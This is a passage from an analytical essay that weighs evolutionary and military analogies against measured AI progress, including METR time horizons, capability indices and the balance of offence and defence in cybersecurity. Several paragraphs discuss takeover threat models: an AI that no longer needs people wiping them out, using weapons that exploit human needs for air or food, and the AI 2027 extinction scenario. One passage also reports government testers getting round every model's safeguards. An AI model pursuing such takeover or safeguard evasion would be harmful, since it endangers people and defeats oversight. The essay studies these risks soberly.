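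However, the main reason rivalry sped up the phages hardly applies to AI. A phage with a fixed host had little room to improve, while an evolving host kept creating new obstacles. When one company releases a better model, proving a theorem or fixing a program doesn't become harder for the others. Developers would have plenty left to improve even without competitors. Rivalry probably speeds up their work mostly by increasing spending and shortening schedules. Paterson's experiment had no equivalent of this, because the phage populations were about the same size in both treatments. His factor of two therefore can't be used as an estimate for AI.

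In 2005 Philippe Aghion and colleagues compared competition and patents across British industries and found that innovation was highest at intermediate levels of competition. They explained that companies at similar levels innovate to get ahead, while companies far behind may give up because catching up would bring them too little profit. Abrams's foxes likewise had less reason to improve when better prey reduced the benefit of doing so. So competition probably speeds up AI progress while several developers are close together, and would do less if one of them got far ahead.

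Attackers and defenders in computer security are much more like phages and bacteria. When a defender fixes a flaw, the attacker has to find a new method, which the defender then has to block. If both use AI, we should expect their methods to change very quickly, though computers might be no safer or more vulnerable overall. This race may fluctuate less than the one in the laboratory, because keeping an old software fix usually has little drawback, whereas resistance makes bacteria grow more slowly.

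## The absence of ultimate weapons in nature and in war

An evolutionary arms race can last for millions of years without either side winning. Lions still hunt zebras, and there are still plenty of zebras. The no-ultimate-weapon argument treats this as a general fact about rivalry and applies it to AI:

1. In hundreds of millions of years, no predator has gained a capability that its prey could not answer.
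2. So opponents normally find an answer to a new technical advantage.
3. An advance in AI is a technical advantage.
4. So no advance in AI should give a company, a country or an AI system a decisive lead that lasts.

People assume this argument more often than they state it in full. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, comes close to stating it. It argues that one species drives another extinct by competing for the same resources, hunting it or changing its environment, and that today's AI can do none of these on its own. Richards and colleagues know of no animal except humans that has wiped out a less intelligent species. Economics from the Top Down's *No, AI Does Not Pose an Existential Risk to Humanity* (2023) also rejects extinction by AI on evolutionary grounds, arguing that evolution rewards competence, which is not the same as intelligence.

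The writer Maxwell Tabarrok makes an economic version of the argument in *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance*. He compares fears about new weapons to the fear that oil would run out. In both cases, people extrapolate one trend and forget that everyone else will adapt. Accurate rifles let an assassin shoot at a president from half a kilometre away, but the Secret Service responded with armoured cars and bulletproof glass. Owners can also afford to spend more on protecting more valuable targets. If $10,000 worth of drones could destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier, its owner would buy any effective defence that cost less than the carrier.

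One reader objected that Tabarrok assumes an affordable defence exists, which is the point in dispute. Another used foxes and rabbits to argue that a balance survives only if the threat changes slowly compared with how fast both sides adapt. A third replied that predators and prey rarely drive each other extinct. The second reader attributed this to the world being large and full of hiding places, and said that plants and insects in a sealed jar often go extinct.

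### What keeps animal weapons in check

Douglas Emlen, a biologist at the University of Montana who wrote *Animal Weapons* (2014), has studied why a few animals grow enormous weapons and most don't. He told the American broadcaster VOA that nearly every animal has a weapon, but most are small and light and take few resources to produce.

Big weapons take resources from the rest of the body. Emlen told the radio programme The World (2014) that elk and moose draw minerals out of their own skeletons to grow antlers, and that some beetles with large horns have stunted eyes or testes. *Tradeoffs explain scaling, sex differences, and seasonal oscillations in the remarkable weapons* reports that male snapping shrimp with bigger claws are more likely to have a mate, but females with bigger claws produce fewer eggs, which helps explain why females have smaller claws for their size. A weapon should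 stop growing when any further growth would lose an animal as many offspring as it gained.

Large weapons aren't always a heavy burden, though. *Juvenile leg autotomy predicts adult male morph in a New Zealand harvestman* lists species in which males with large weapons don't have smaller testes or move much less easily. Animals can also evolve ways to reduce the burden, which *Phenotypic Matching Without Genetic Correlation in Dimorphic Legs of Bulb Mites* calls "compensatory traits". The burden therefore slows the growth of weapons but doesn't set a fixed limit.

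Strengthening one trait can also weaken another. In Kalb's *Q&A with Douglas J. Emlen* (2015), Emlen says that predators can carry bulky weapons only if they ambush their prey. Sabre-toothed cats had huge canines but could not have chased animals over long distances. *Brains vs Brawn* cites a finding that mammals defended by spines, armour or noxious sprays tend to have smaller brains for their size.

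A successful weapon also increases the reward for getting around it. Male dung beetles with long horns guard the tunnels where females lay their eggs. Small males can't win a fight at the entrance, so some dig a side tunnel to reach the female. The more large males invest in horns, the more a small male gains by avoiding a fight.

Finally, a predator that eats all its prey may starve. In the 1930s the biologist Georgy Gause put the single-celled *Paramecium* in test tubes with its single-celled predator, *Didinium*. The predators ate every *Paramecium* and then died out. When he added sediment, some prey survived by hiding in it, and the predators starved. In the bare tubes, the threat of starvation had not protected the prey, because no *Didinium* could hold back for the sake of its descendants.

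Emlen's most striking examples are only indirectly relevant to predators and prey because, according to Scientific American's *The Weapons of Sexual Rivalry*, the most extreme animal weapons evolved through competition for mates. A stag wins by driving off a rival and has no reason to exterminate other stags.

Emlen thinks that animal and human arms races begin, proceed and end in the same way. He identifies three conditions for one to start: strong competition, something valuable that an individual can defend, and fights between two opponents at a time. *Cybernetic combatants support the importance of duels in the evolution of extreme weapons* (Fea, Boisseau and colleagues, 2020) tested the last condition with computer-controlled fighters in a war game. A stronger fighter had a disproportionate advantage in a duel, but the advantage shrank as more fighters joined. If the same is true of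 AI, a technical lead should be less decisive among five developers than between two, although a war game is only weak evidence about companies or states.

### Snakes that outran their prey

The first premise of the argument is false in at least a few places on the west coast of North America. Newts there carry tetrodotoxin, a poison that blocks nerve signals, and the most poisonous contain enough to kill 10 to 20 people. Garter snakes still eat the newts, and some snake populations have evolved changes in the proteins the poison binds to and tolerate 10 to 1,000 times as much of it as related species do.

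*Phenotypic Mismatches Reveal Escape from Arms-Race Coevolution* (Hanifin, Brodie and Brodie, 2008) compared newts' poison with snakes' resistance at 28 sites, using 383 newts and existing measurements of 2,449 snakes. It estimated how fast an average local snake could crawl after eating a local newt. A snake that keeps more than 85% of its normal speed is practically unharmed, while one that falls below 15% is helpless or dead. If every meal at a site leaves the snake above 85%, or every meal leaves it below 15%, slightly stronger poison or resistance makes no difference, and neither species puts pressure on the other to evolve.

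The snakes were ahead at all ten sites where newts and snakes were mismatched. At six of these, the newts had little or no poison and the snakes had only the resistance they had inherited from their ancestors, so the race had probably never started. At the other four, the newts were moderately to highly poisonous, but the snakes could eat them without harm. These snake populations belong to two related groups, so they probably escaped the race only once or twice. At one site, a single change in one protein accounts for the snakes' extreme resistance.

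The newts at those four sites have no effective defence against the snakes, so the snakes' resistance counts as an ultimate weapon, at least for now. But the newts haven't died out. The snakes also eat other prey, and the poison still works on other predators. A predator can therefore completely overcome one defence without destroying its prey.

A closer match between the two species doesn't prove that the prey responded to the predator. *The geographic mosaic of arms race coevolution is closely matched to prey population structure* (Hague, Stokes and colleagues, 2020) compared snakes and newts at nine sites in Washington and Oregon and found them roughly matched at each. The snakes' resistance had clearly adapted to the local newts' poison. But the genetic relationships between newt populations predicted the newts' toxicity better than the local snakes' resistance did. The snakes seem to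 have adapted to the newts much more than the reverse.

### Victims that ran out of time

The outcome is much worse when an attacker arrives from elsewhere. Brown tree snakes reached Guam soon after the Second World War, probably in military cargo. Within about 40 years, they had eliminated nearly all the native forest birds, which had evolved without a predator like them. A predator can hunt one kind of prey to extinction if it has other food, and the snakes could live on lizards and small mammals as the birds disappeared.

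Diseases can do the same. A fungus from Asia reached New York around 1900 and killed three to four billion American chestnut trees over the next 50 years. Chinese chestnuts, whose ancestors had lived with the fungus, usually survive it.

Rabbits in Australia evolved resistance to the myxoma virus, which at first killed more than 99% of those it infected. The government released the virus in 1950 to control the rabbits, and it soon became less deadly. After seven epidemics, a strain that killed 90% of rabbits with no history of the disease killed only about 25% of wild rabbits from the affected area. But Australia had hundreds of millions of rabbits, which breed within months of birth. A small population of slow-breeding animals would have had far fewer resistant individuals and far fewer generations in which to recover.

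Large mammals were in that position when human hunters spread around the world. A 2006 review by Paul Koch and Anthony Barnosky estimated how many genera of mammals weighing over 44 kilograms each continent lost late in the ice age and soon after. Australia lost 88%, South America 83% and North America 72%, but Africa lost only 18%. African animals had lived alongside humans and their ancestors for millions of years, which may explain why more of them survived. The climate was also changing, and researchers still disagree about how much hunting contributed on each continent. They disagree much less about New Zealand, where people arrived around 1300 and the moas, giant flightless birds, disappeared within about two centuries.

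Hunters don't need to kill many animals to cause an extinction. Suppose a population of 10,000 large animals shrinks by 2% a year because hunting slightly exceeds births. It falls to a single animal after

ln(10,000) ÷ −ln(0.98) ≈ 456 years.

If a generation lasts 20 years, the animals have only about 23 generations to evolve a defense, while hunters can invent a better spear and teach everyone to make it within one generation.

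A species can devastate others without having a weapon or competing with them. Microbes that released oxygen as a waste product changed the atmosphere about 2.4 billion years ago. Oxygen was poisonous to many of the microbes then alive, though few fossils survive to show how many died out. Descendants of these microbes still live in mud, deep water and animal guts, where there is little oxygen. The spread of plants in the Late Devonian, more than 350 million years ago, also changed the atmosphere and may have contributed to a mass extinction that removed three-quarters of all species. Richards and colleagues use this example to show that the more intelligent species doesn't always win.

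Except for the rabbits, these victims did not develop an effective defense in time. Most faced a threat that had arisen elsewhere and was new to them. Lions and zebras have had millions of years to adapt to each other, so their contest is a poor guide to the first encounter between humans and a much more capable AI system.

### How much an absence can prove

A biologist who studies only living species will underestimate how often one side wins decisively, because the losers are extinct. Suppose 1,000 contests between predators and prey begin every million years. In 100 of them, the predator gains an advantage the prey cannot counter, and the prey dies out within 100,000 years. The other 900 stay balanced for ten million years. At any moment, about 10 decisive contests and 9,000 balanced ones are under way, so only about 0.1% of the visible contests will end decisively, although 10% of all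 contests do.

This is an observation selection effect, and fossils correct it only partly. More than 99% of the species that ever lived have died out, but a fossil shell seldom shows whether a predator, a disease or a change in climate wiped out the species. Fossils can't correct the bias at all in the worst case, because a weapon that destroyed all complex life would have left nobody to study it.

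Even with a perfect record, an absence proves only a limited amount. If each contest has a probability p of ending decisively, the probability that none of N independent contests does so is (1 − p)ᴺ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ N when N is large,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 100 contests and no decisive one, p could still be as high as 3%.

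The difficulty is deciding what counts as an independent contest.

| What counts as one contest | N | 95% upper limit if none was decisive |
|---|---|---|
| Each separate origin of powered flight | 4 | 53% |
| Each separate origin of venom | about 100 | 3% |
| Each living species of spider | about 50,000 | 0.006% |

Spiders inherited their fangs and venom from common ancestors, so 50,000 species aren't 50,000 independent trials, and counting them that way gives the most reassuring answer. Counting separate origins avoids much of this problem but leaves far fewer trials. The selection effect weakens the limit further. If biologists would notice only one in ten decisive contests, the chance that a contest is decisive could still be as high as about 30% after 100 contests without a known case.

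Even a limit of 3% for each contest would not be very reassuring. If AI developers make 50 major advances and each has an independent 3% chance of being decisive, the chance that at least one is decisive is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78%. The true probability could be far lower than 3%, but this calculation can't show that.

The formula also holds only if there are no decisive cases, and humans seem to be one. As far as we know, general intelligence combined with accumulating culture evolved only once, and many large animals never evolved an effective defense against it. This single case is the closest natural precedent for advanced AI, and it counts against the argument.

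The record of evolution also provides no evidence about anything evolution could not build. Project Syndicate's *It's a Smaller World* discusses "grey goo", the fear that tiny self-copying machines could consume everything on Earth. A machine that copies itself would have more than a million descendants after 20 doublings. But bacteria already copy themselves, and they haven't consumed the planet, because they can't travel far unaided and run out of material. The article argues that tiny machines would face the same limits.

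That argument is reasonable for machines that work much as bacteria do, but weaker for designs that natural selection could never reach by small, useful steps. In a 2024 *Science* article, 38 scientists warned against creating "mirror" bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all known life. Immune systems might fail to recognise such bacteria, and many organisms that eat ordinary bacteria might be unable to digest them. No existing microbe could gradually turn into one, since nearly all its molecules would have to change at once. The absence of mirror bacteria from nature is therefore almost no evidence of how dangerous they would be.

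### The atomic bomb as a test

The atomic bomb is the strongest candidate for an ultimate weapon. In *The Absolute Weapon* (1946), the strategist Bernard Brodie argued that there was no adequate defence against it and probably never would be. In response to the popular view that every weapon is eventually countered, he wrote that nobody had found an adequate defence against the bullet after five centuries of firearms.

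Brodie also showed that a good defence against ordinary weapons could be useless against atomic ones. One day in August 1944, British defenders shot down 97 of the 101 German flying bombs that approached London. That was an excellent result, but it would have been a disaster if the other four had been atomic bombs. If each bomb has a 4% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 100 does is 98%.

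The atomic bomb was a technical leap. The Hiroshima bomb weighed about 4.4 tonnes and exploded with the force of some 15,000 tonnes of TNT, about 3,400 times its own weight. The best conventional explosives release at most about twice as much energy as TNT. AI Impacts estimated, as noted earlier, that nuclear weapons represented about 7,000 years of previous progress in explosive energy per unit of weight. The jump in military usefulness was much smaller at first. In March 1945, around 300 American bombers carrying incendiary bombs had killed roughly as many people in Tokyo in one night as the atomic bomb later killed in Hiroshima.

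The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years, from July 1945 to August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. The United States had about nine bombs at the end of 1946, probably too few to defeat a country as large as the Soviet Union quickly. The conclusion that no lead lasts was right in this case, but the Soviet Union ended the lead by copying the bomb rather than by finding a defense against it. Eighty years after the first test, no country can reliably stop a large nuclear attack.

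Deterrence and restraint have protected people instead. The Hoover Institution describes how the superpowers limited their arsenals, made them more transparent to each other and avoided strategies that depended on using them. According to one comment on Cullen O'Keefe's *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, weapons that could make the planet unfit for civilisation already exist, and the only defence so far has been to persuade people not to use them.

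Animals also deter one another. Large antlers take a lot of resources to grow, so they are reliable evidence of strength, and weaker stags usually retreat without a fight. But when stags do fight, they don't threaten every other deer. Science News' *Animal Weapons* reports Emlen's warning that nuclear and biological weapons have created an arms race with no counterpart in nature. These weapons, which most resemble an ultimate weapon, are therefore an important exception to his claim that animal and human weapons evolve in the same way.

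A brief advantage can also have permanent effects. In an earlier essay, Tabarrok found it reassuring that the rate of deaths in war shows no clear long-run trend. O'Keefe replied that this rate doesn't measure the balance between attack and defence, and that a society wiped out by its neighbour gains nothing if the neighbour's advantage later disappears. For example, Spanish soldiers with horses and steel weapons seized the Inca emperor in 1532. By 1536 the Incas had learned to fight cavalry on steep ground and were using some captured horses and weapons, but they still lost their empire.

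### Whether a lead in AI would last

Only some of the limits on animal weapons apply to AI. Training a large model is expensive, but copying it to another computer costs almost nothing, while every stag has to grow his own antlers. Better training often improves a model at many tasks at once, whereas a sabre-toothed cat gave up speed for its teeth. Countermeasures still limit AI, because rivals and defenders study any capability that becomes common. A predator that depends on one prey species also starves if it wipes that species out, and AI similarly depends on people for power, chips and repairs. Richards and colleagues think this dependence makes cooperation much more likely than conflict, but they accept that this would change if machines could run the whole supply chain. A predator with other food can survive wiping out its prey, and an AI system that no longer needed people could survive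 wiping them out.

O'Keefe adds that human attackers usually have to worry that their enemies will copy a new weapon, so they have a reason to develop defences against it. But an AI system might use a weapon that exploits people's need for air or food and doesn't threaten machines. It would then have no need to develop a defence that people could later copy.

So far, AI developers have caught up with one another quickly. Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a Capabilities Index. OpenAI has held first place on it for much of the time since 2024, but competitors have overtaken it. For example, GPT-5 led when it came out in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed it in November. Epoch AI also estimated in 2025 that models anyone can download took about three months, on average, to catch up with the best closed models.

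These short leads are evidence that advances so far haven't been decisive, but there have been few such leads. If ten models have taken the lead without gaining a decisive advantage, the exact version of the earlier calculation gives an upper limit of 26% on the chance that the next one will gain it. That limit assumes the next lead will be like the previous ones, which is doubtful if newer models can do much more of the work of building their successors.

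A three-month lag matters more the faster AI improves. If some ability doubles every four months, a developer three months ahead has about 1.7 times as much of it as its rival. If the ability doubles every week, it doubles 13 times in three months, and the leader has about 8,000 times as much. A rival that copies each advance just as quickly in both cases could still be helpless in the second.

Some writers expect AI to be decisive in war. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article for military readers, discusses artificial general intelligence as the ultimate asymmetric weapon, surpassing even nuclear weapons. Zvi's *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* summarises a proposal that lists drone swarms, new electromagnetic weapons and decisive cyber weapons among the ways AI could bring military dominance. None of these possibilities has yet given any country such dominance.

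*AI 2027* is one detailed scenario of this kind, and includes an ending in which a highly capable AI system kills humanity. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that the AI's abilities grow enormously while everyone else's defences stay about the same. The scenario also expects technology to cure cancer and even ageing by 2029, and he argues that a world with medicine that advanced should be much harder to attack with a disease.

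This is a good objection to the scenario, but it doesn't show that the defences would arrive first. People would have to build them, pay for them and put them in place before an attack. They would also need AI systems they could trust working on defence.

### Attack and defence in software

AI is already changing both attack and defence in computer security. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, and neither attackers nor defenders have won. In a review of writing on attack and defence, Cunningham (2025) quotes a standard measure of the balance, which is the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces defending it. If an attacker needs at least $3 million of forces to overcome $1 million of defences, the ratio is three and defenders have the advantage. "Territory" is harder to define on a computer network. The Course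 Correct's *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance* argues that there is no single balance between attack and defence.

When both sides in a conflict gain resources, they don't necessarily benefit equally. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, 2019) presents simple models of invasions and cyberattacks in which growing investment by both sides favours attackers at first and defenders later.

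For example, suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each have a chance p of finding any given flaw. The defender fixes every flaw it finds. The attacker gets in if it finds at least one flaw that the defender missed, which has a probability of 1 − (1 − p(1 − p))¹⁰⁰.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker gets in |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% |
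| 1% | 63% |
| 50% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 10% |

When both sides are poor at finding flaws, better tools help the attacker, because the defender fixes few of the flaws the attacker finds. When both are very good, hardly any flaws are left. AI could therefore make software less secure for some years and more secure afterwards, even if both sides always had equally good tools. The later improvement depends on a limited supply of flaws. If programmers keep adding new code with new flaws, the defender may never catch up.

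The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured rapid improvement in the skills used in cyberattacks. In December 2025 it reported that models completed about half of its apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024, and that one model had completed tasks that normally require an expert with over ten years of experience. AI is getting better at work that attackers do, but that doesn't necessarily mean attackers are winning, because defenders can use many of the same skills to find and fix flaws, and a test task usually has no skilled defender responding to each move.

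The institute also tested how well AI companies can stop people from misusing their models. Its experts found ways round the safeguards of every system they tested. But for one kind of misuse, this took about ten minutes with one model and more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, with another released six months later.

Defenders often lose because they are slow to use a defense they already have. In March 2017, Microsoft released a fix for a serious flaw in Windows. Two months later, the WannaCry attack used that flaw to infect more than 200,000 computers that didn't have the fix, including many in British hospitals. AI can help write fixes faster, but a hospital may still have to test them and wait for a safe time to restart its machines. If attackers can exploit a newly published flaw within hours, a fix that takes two months to install will come too late.

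## How the analogies compare with the measured pace of AI

Researchers now measure many abilities from one AI model to the next, including skill at cyberattacks. Moravec, Hanson and Yudkowsky had no such measurements when they first argued from the history of life. There are now several years of results to compare with their predictions, although the measures are flawed and many of the predictions are about events that haven't happened yet.

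### Task length, index points and single tests

The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR gives people and models the same tasks, mostly in software, and times the people. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. For example, a model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

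In January 2026 METR (2026) reported that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Its previous set of tasks had given 109 days. With the new tasks, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. Over a year the difference is considerable:

2^(365/109) ≈ 10, but 2^(365/89) ≈ 17.

In later readings, the doubling time is closer to four months, or eightfold growth a year. From 2019 to 2025 as a whole, it was about seven months, or a little over threefold growth a year.

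The tests are also nearly too easy to measure the best models. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January that the longest time horizon would rise from about five hours to about 24 by the end of 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of 12 hours by early March, so more than half of the doublings she expected for the year had apparently already happened. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which covers more than a year of progress at one doubling every four months.

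The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are only slightly harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but that difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's January table lists GPT-4, from 2023, at 3.5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, at 60 minutes, so some of the rapid growth between them came in the range where longer tasks are only slightly harder.

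On 20 November METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse when a task needs judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

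Real work is messier than most test tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts based on tests greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing.

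A rough calculation supports Naam's claim about the gap, but supports his claim about growth only at high success rates. If success falls with task length along the kind of curve METR uses, OpenAI's figures imply that the 50% time horizon rose from about 50 minutes to a little over two hours. These horizons are far below METR's, but they imply a doubling time of about five months. The 80% time horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. The 80% estimates extend the curve well beyond the data, so the exact numbers are unreliable. Still, someone who needs AI to succeed 80% of the time may have seen much less progress than someone who needs it to succeed only half the time.

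In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best score on its Capabilities Index had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, close to its earlier estimate of 15. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and its GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. The points have no natural unit, so nobody can convert 14 points a year into a doubling time.

Progress on a single test can look very different. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of small interactive games without instructions, and people can solve all of them. By the foundation's figures, the best model scored 0.5% at first. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and Astra scored 62.7% in early September.

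### Why some measures jump

Percentages make steady progress look sudden. Scores of 0.5%, 30.2% and 62.7% correspond to odds of about 1 to 199, 1 to 2.3 and 1.7 to 1. The odds therefore grew about 86-fold in the first four months and about fourfold in the next six weeks, which is roughly threefold per month in both periods. Three scores from two companies' models can't establish a trend, but they are compatible with steady growth. Scores also depend on the software around a model. On the same day in September, Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 when it used OpenAI's features for managing its context, the material a model works from.

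An index that combines many tests rises more smoothly than scores on a single test because models master the tests at different times. Similarly, LEDs improved very quickly after their invention, but the best light source of any kind improved more gradually, because older lamps were already fairly good when LEDs overtook them.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, doubts that any of these measures can settle whether progress is smooth. One more point on a test might represent a trivial improvement or an enormous one, whereas one degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature anywhere on the scale. If a test consisted of problems that no scientist had been able to solve, going from 0% to 1% could matter more than going from 1% to 50%. On this view, we can usually use a test to rank two models, but not to measure how much better one is than the other.

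A famous unsolved problem is an extreme kind of benchmark, because the score is either zero or one. In late November, Zvi's *AI #196* reported that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, and that their computer-checkable proof had shrunk from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Even if the claim holds up, we can't tell from one theorem whether the ability behind it grew gradually.

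*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a better candidate for a jump. It measures what a model can do without chain of thought, the written working that most models produce before they answer. The same project had earlier forecast that this time horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and would be about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra's is probably between 15 and 40 minutes, about three years ahead of that forecast. But the tests are nearly too easy for Astra, and the true figure could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour.

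A jump of three years' progress is well short of ten years' progress, the smallest jump that AI Impacts counted in its study of discontinuities. But that threshold suits slower technologies, such as steamships, better than AI. If a quantity doubles every four months, ten years of progress is 30 doublings, or a factor of about a billion. To count as a discontinuity, a model with a time horizon of one hour would have to be followed by one with a time horizon of over 100,000 years. The absence of a ten-year jump is therefore very weak evidence that AI progress is smooth.

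### Predictions and outcomes

| Argument | Prediction | Position in November 2026 | Can we judge it yet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec's animal ladder | Robots match lizards by 2010 and humans by 2040, with abstract reasoning last | AI can reason and converse but can't reliably do housework | The order and the first date were wrong; 2040 is still open |
| Evolution anchor | 10⁴¹ operations would be enough for transformative AI | The largest known training runs are about 14 factors of ten smaller | No |
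| Hanson's growth modes | World output doubles every week or two, starting by about 2074 | World output takes about 20 years to double | No |
| Kurzweil's milestones | A singularity in 2045 | Fast progress in AI, ordinary growth in the economy | No |
| Human-chimpanzee argument | Ability rises suddenly somewhere near human level | Jumps on single tests, steady growth on the broad index | Only partly |
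| Christiano's slow takeoff | World output doubles within four years before it doubles within one | Neither has happened | No |
| Arms races | Rivalry speeds up progress | Fast progress among close rivals | No, because nobody can observe the same field without rivalry |
| No ultimate weapon | Rivals catch up with every advance | The lead has changed hands several times | It fits so far, but the cases are few |

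Moravec's ladder is the only clear failure in the table. Most of the other predictions could hardly have failed yet, even if the reasoning behind them is wrong. Christiano's prediction, for example, will remain untested until the world economy grows much faster than it ever has.

The human-chimpanzee argument is hard to judge because AI models have no single level of ability. OpenAI's agents succeed 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. AI seems to be reaching human level at different times in different kinds of work, which would spread any jump out over time. Defenders of the argument can still say the threshold for a jump lies ahead, perhaps at the point where AI can do every part of AI research.

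### Where the comparison with evolution breaks down

A prediction may also match the results by luck if AI development doesn't work as evolution does. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects to the analogy with evolution in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). He criticises a picture of AGI development in which people run an automated search, the search does nearly all the design work, and the resulting system is intelligent on its own once the search has stopped. Evolution fits this picture, since it designed the brain from scratch and people can think without waiting for their descendants to evolve. Byrnes expects AGI development to lack at least one of these three features.

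He prefers to compare evolution with engineers, the human genome with the program they write, a person's lifetime of learning with the training of a model, and an adult's thinking with the behaviour of the trained model. He thinks almost everything a person knows must come from learning, because the genome contains less than a gigabyte of information while the outer layer of the brain has more than 100 trillion synapses.

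Byrnes supports this partly with history. People built aircraft by studying birds and aerodynamics, not by breeding generations of flying machines, and people also designed every well-known learning algorithm. He also argues that an automated search could be too slow. If an AI system has to build its knowledge of the world from nothing, and testing each new design therefore takes six months, the search would get only 40 trials in 20 years. Our ancestors have had roughly a quarter of a million generations since they separated from those of chimpanzees. With only 40 trials, engineers would have to study each result and work out what to change.

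He also argues that an automated search would find designs that run slowly. If the search can use only one kind of calculation, such as multiplying tables of numbers, it may find a way to sort a list with it, but an ordinary sorting program would be far faster.

Some developments since 2021 count against Byrnes. Language models can learn from material in their instructions, a skill that training produced without anyone designing it. Byrnes knew that GPT-3 could do this to some extent, but he doubted that such a model could keep expanding its knowledge without further training. Models that mostly don't change after training now do hours of research work. They also write and run ordinary programs, which avoids some of the inefficiency he described.

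His objection still matters for forecasts of speed. If engineers are doing most of what evolution did, we can't use the hundreds of millions of years evolution took to estimate how long engineers will take. Engineering should be faster, but the comparison doesn't show how much faster.

### Direction, borrowing and money

AI training calculates which changes to a model will reduce its errors, while natural selection depends on useful mutations arising by chance. In a model with n parameters, a small random step typically makes only about 1/√n as much progress as a step of the same size in the best direction. With a trillion parameters, the random step makes about one millionth as much progress. This is a strong reason to expect AI to improve faster than animals evolved.

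The advantage is smaller when success is hard to define. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things and learns from a signal of success, such as whether a program passes its tests. This has worked especially well for programming and mathematics, because a computer can check the answers. It works less well for choosing a research question, where nobody may know for months whether the choice was good. This fits METR's finding that models could not design useful tests of AI. It also suggests that anyone who extrapolates from programming will overestimate how fast AI improves at other work.

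Developers can also borrow from unrelated designs, which animals generally can't. An owl can't acquire a bat's sonar, and chimpanzees couldn't acquire whatever improved the brains of early humans. But after researchers at Google published the transformer in 2017, OpenAI, Anthropic and others built their language models on it. If five companies each have two good ideas a year and share them all, each company has ten to work with instead of two. Borrowing should speed up the whole field and make it harder for one company to leap ahead.

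Borrowing isn't unique to technology, since bacteria often pass genes to other species. Borrowing between companies also depends on them publishing what they find, which they may do less as the research becomes more valuable. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends this by saying that the details could help others go faster. If every leading company keeps such details secret, the field may progress more slowly, but one company's lead could last longer.

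Budgets are a further difference. An animal's food supply doesn't grow several-fold every year, but AI companies' revenue has done so. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, leaving out Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold when he wrote in 2026. That pays for more chips and researchers, so it makes progress faster now, but it can't continue for long. If the companies' revenue started at $100 billion and grew eightfold a year, it would pass the current output of the world economy, about $120 trillion, in

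ln(1,200) ÷ ln(8) ≈ 3.4 years.

*METR Time Horizons* estimates that time horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, and predicts slower growth from 2026 or 2027 for a related reason. Developers could increase their spending on reinforcement learning very quickly while it was a tiny part of their total spending, but once it is a large part, it can't grow much faster than the total. Extrapolating the present pace for a decade therefore assumes that something else will replace the rapid growth in spending.

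### AI that speeds up AI research

No animal has ever redesigned its own brain, so evolution offers almost no guide to what will happen if AI speeds up AI research. This feedback could make even recent growth rates useless for forecasting. Suppose some ability takes four months to double, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The eleventh doubling then takes 1.4 months, and if nothing intervened, infinitely many doublings would fit into

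4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 40 months.

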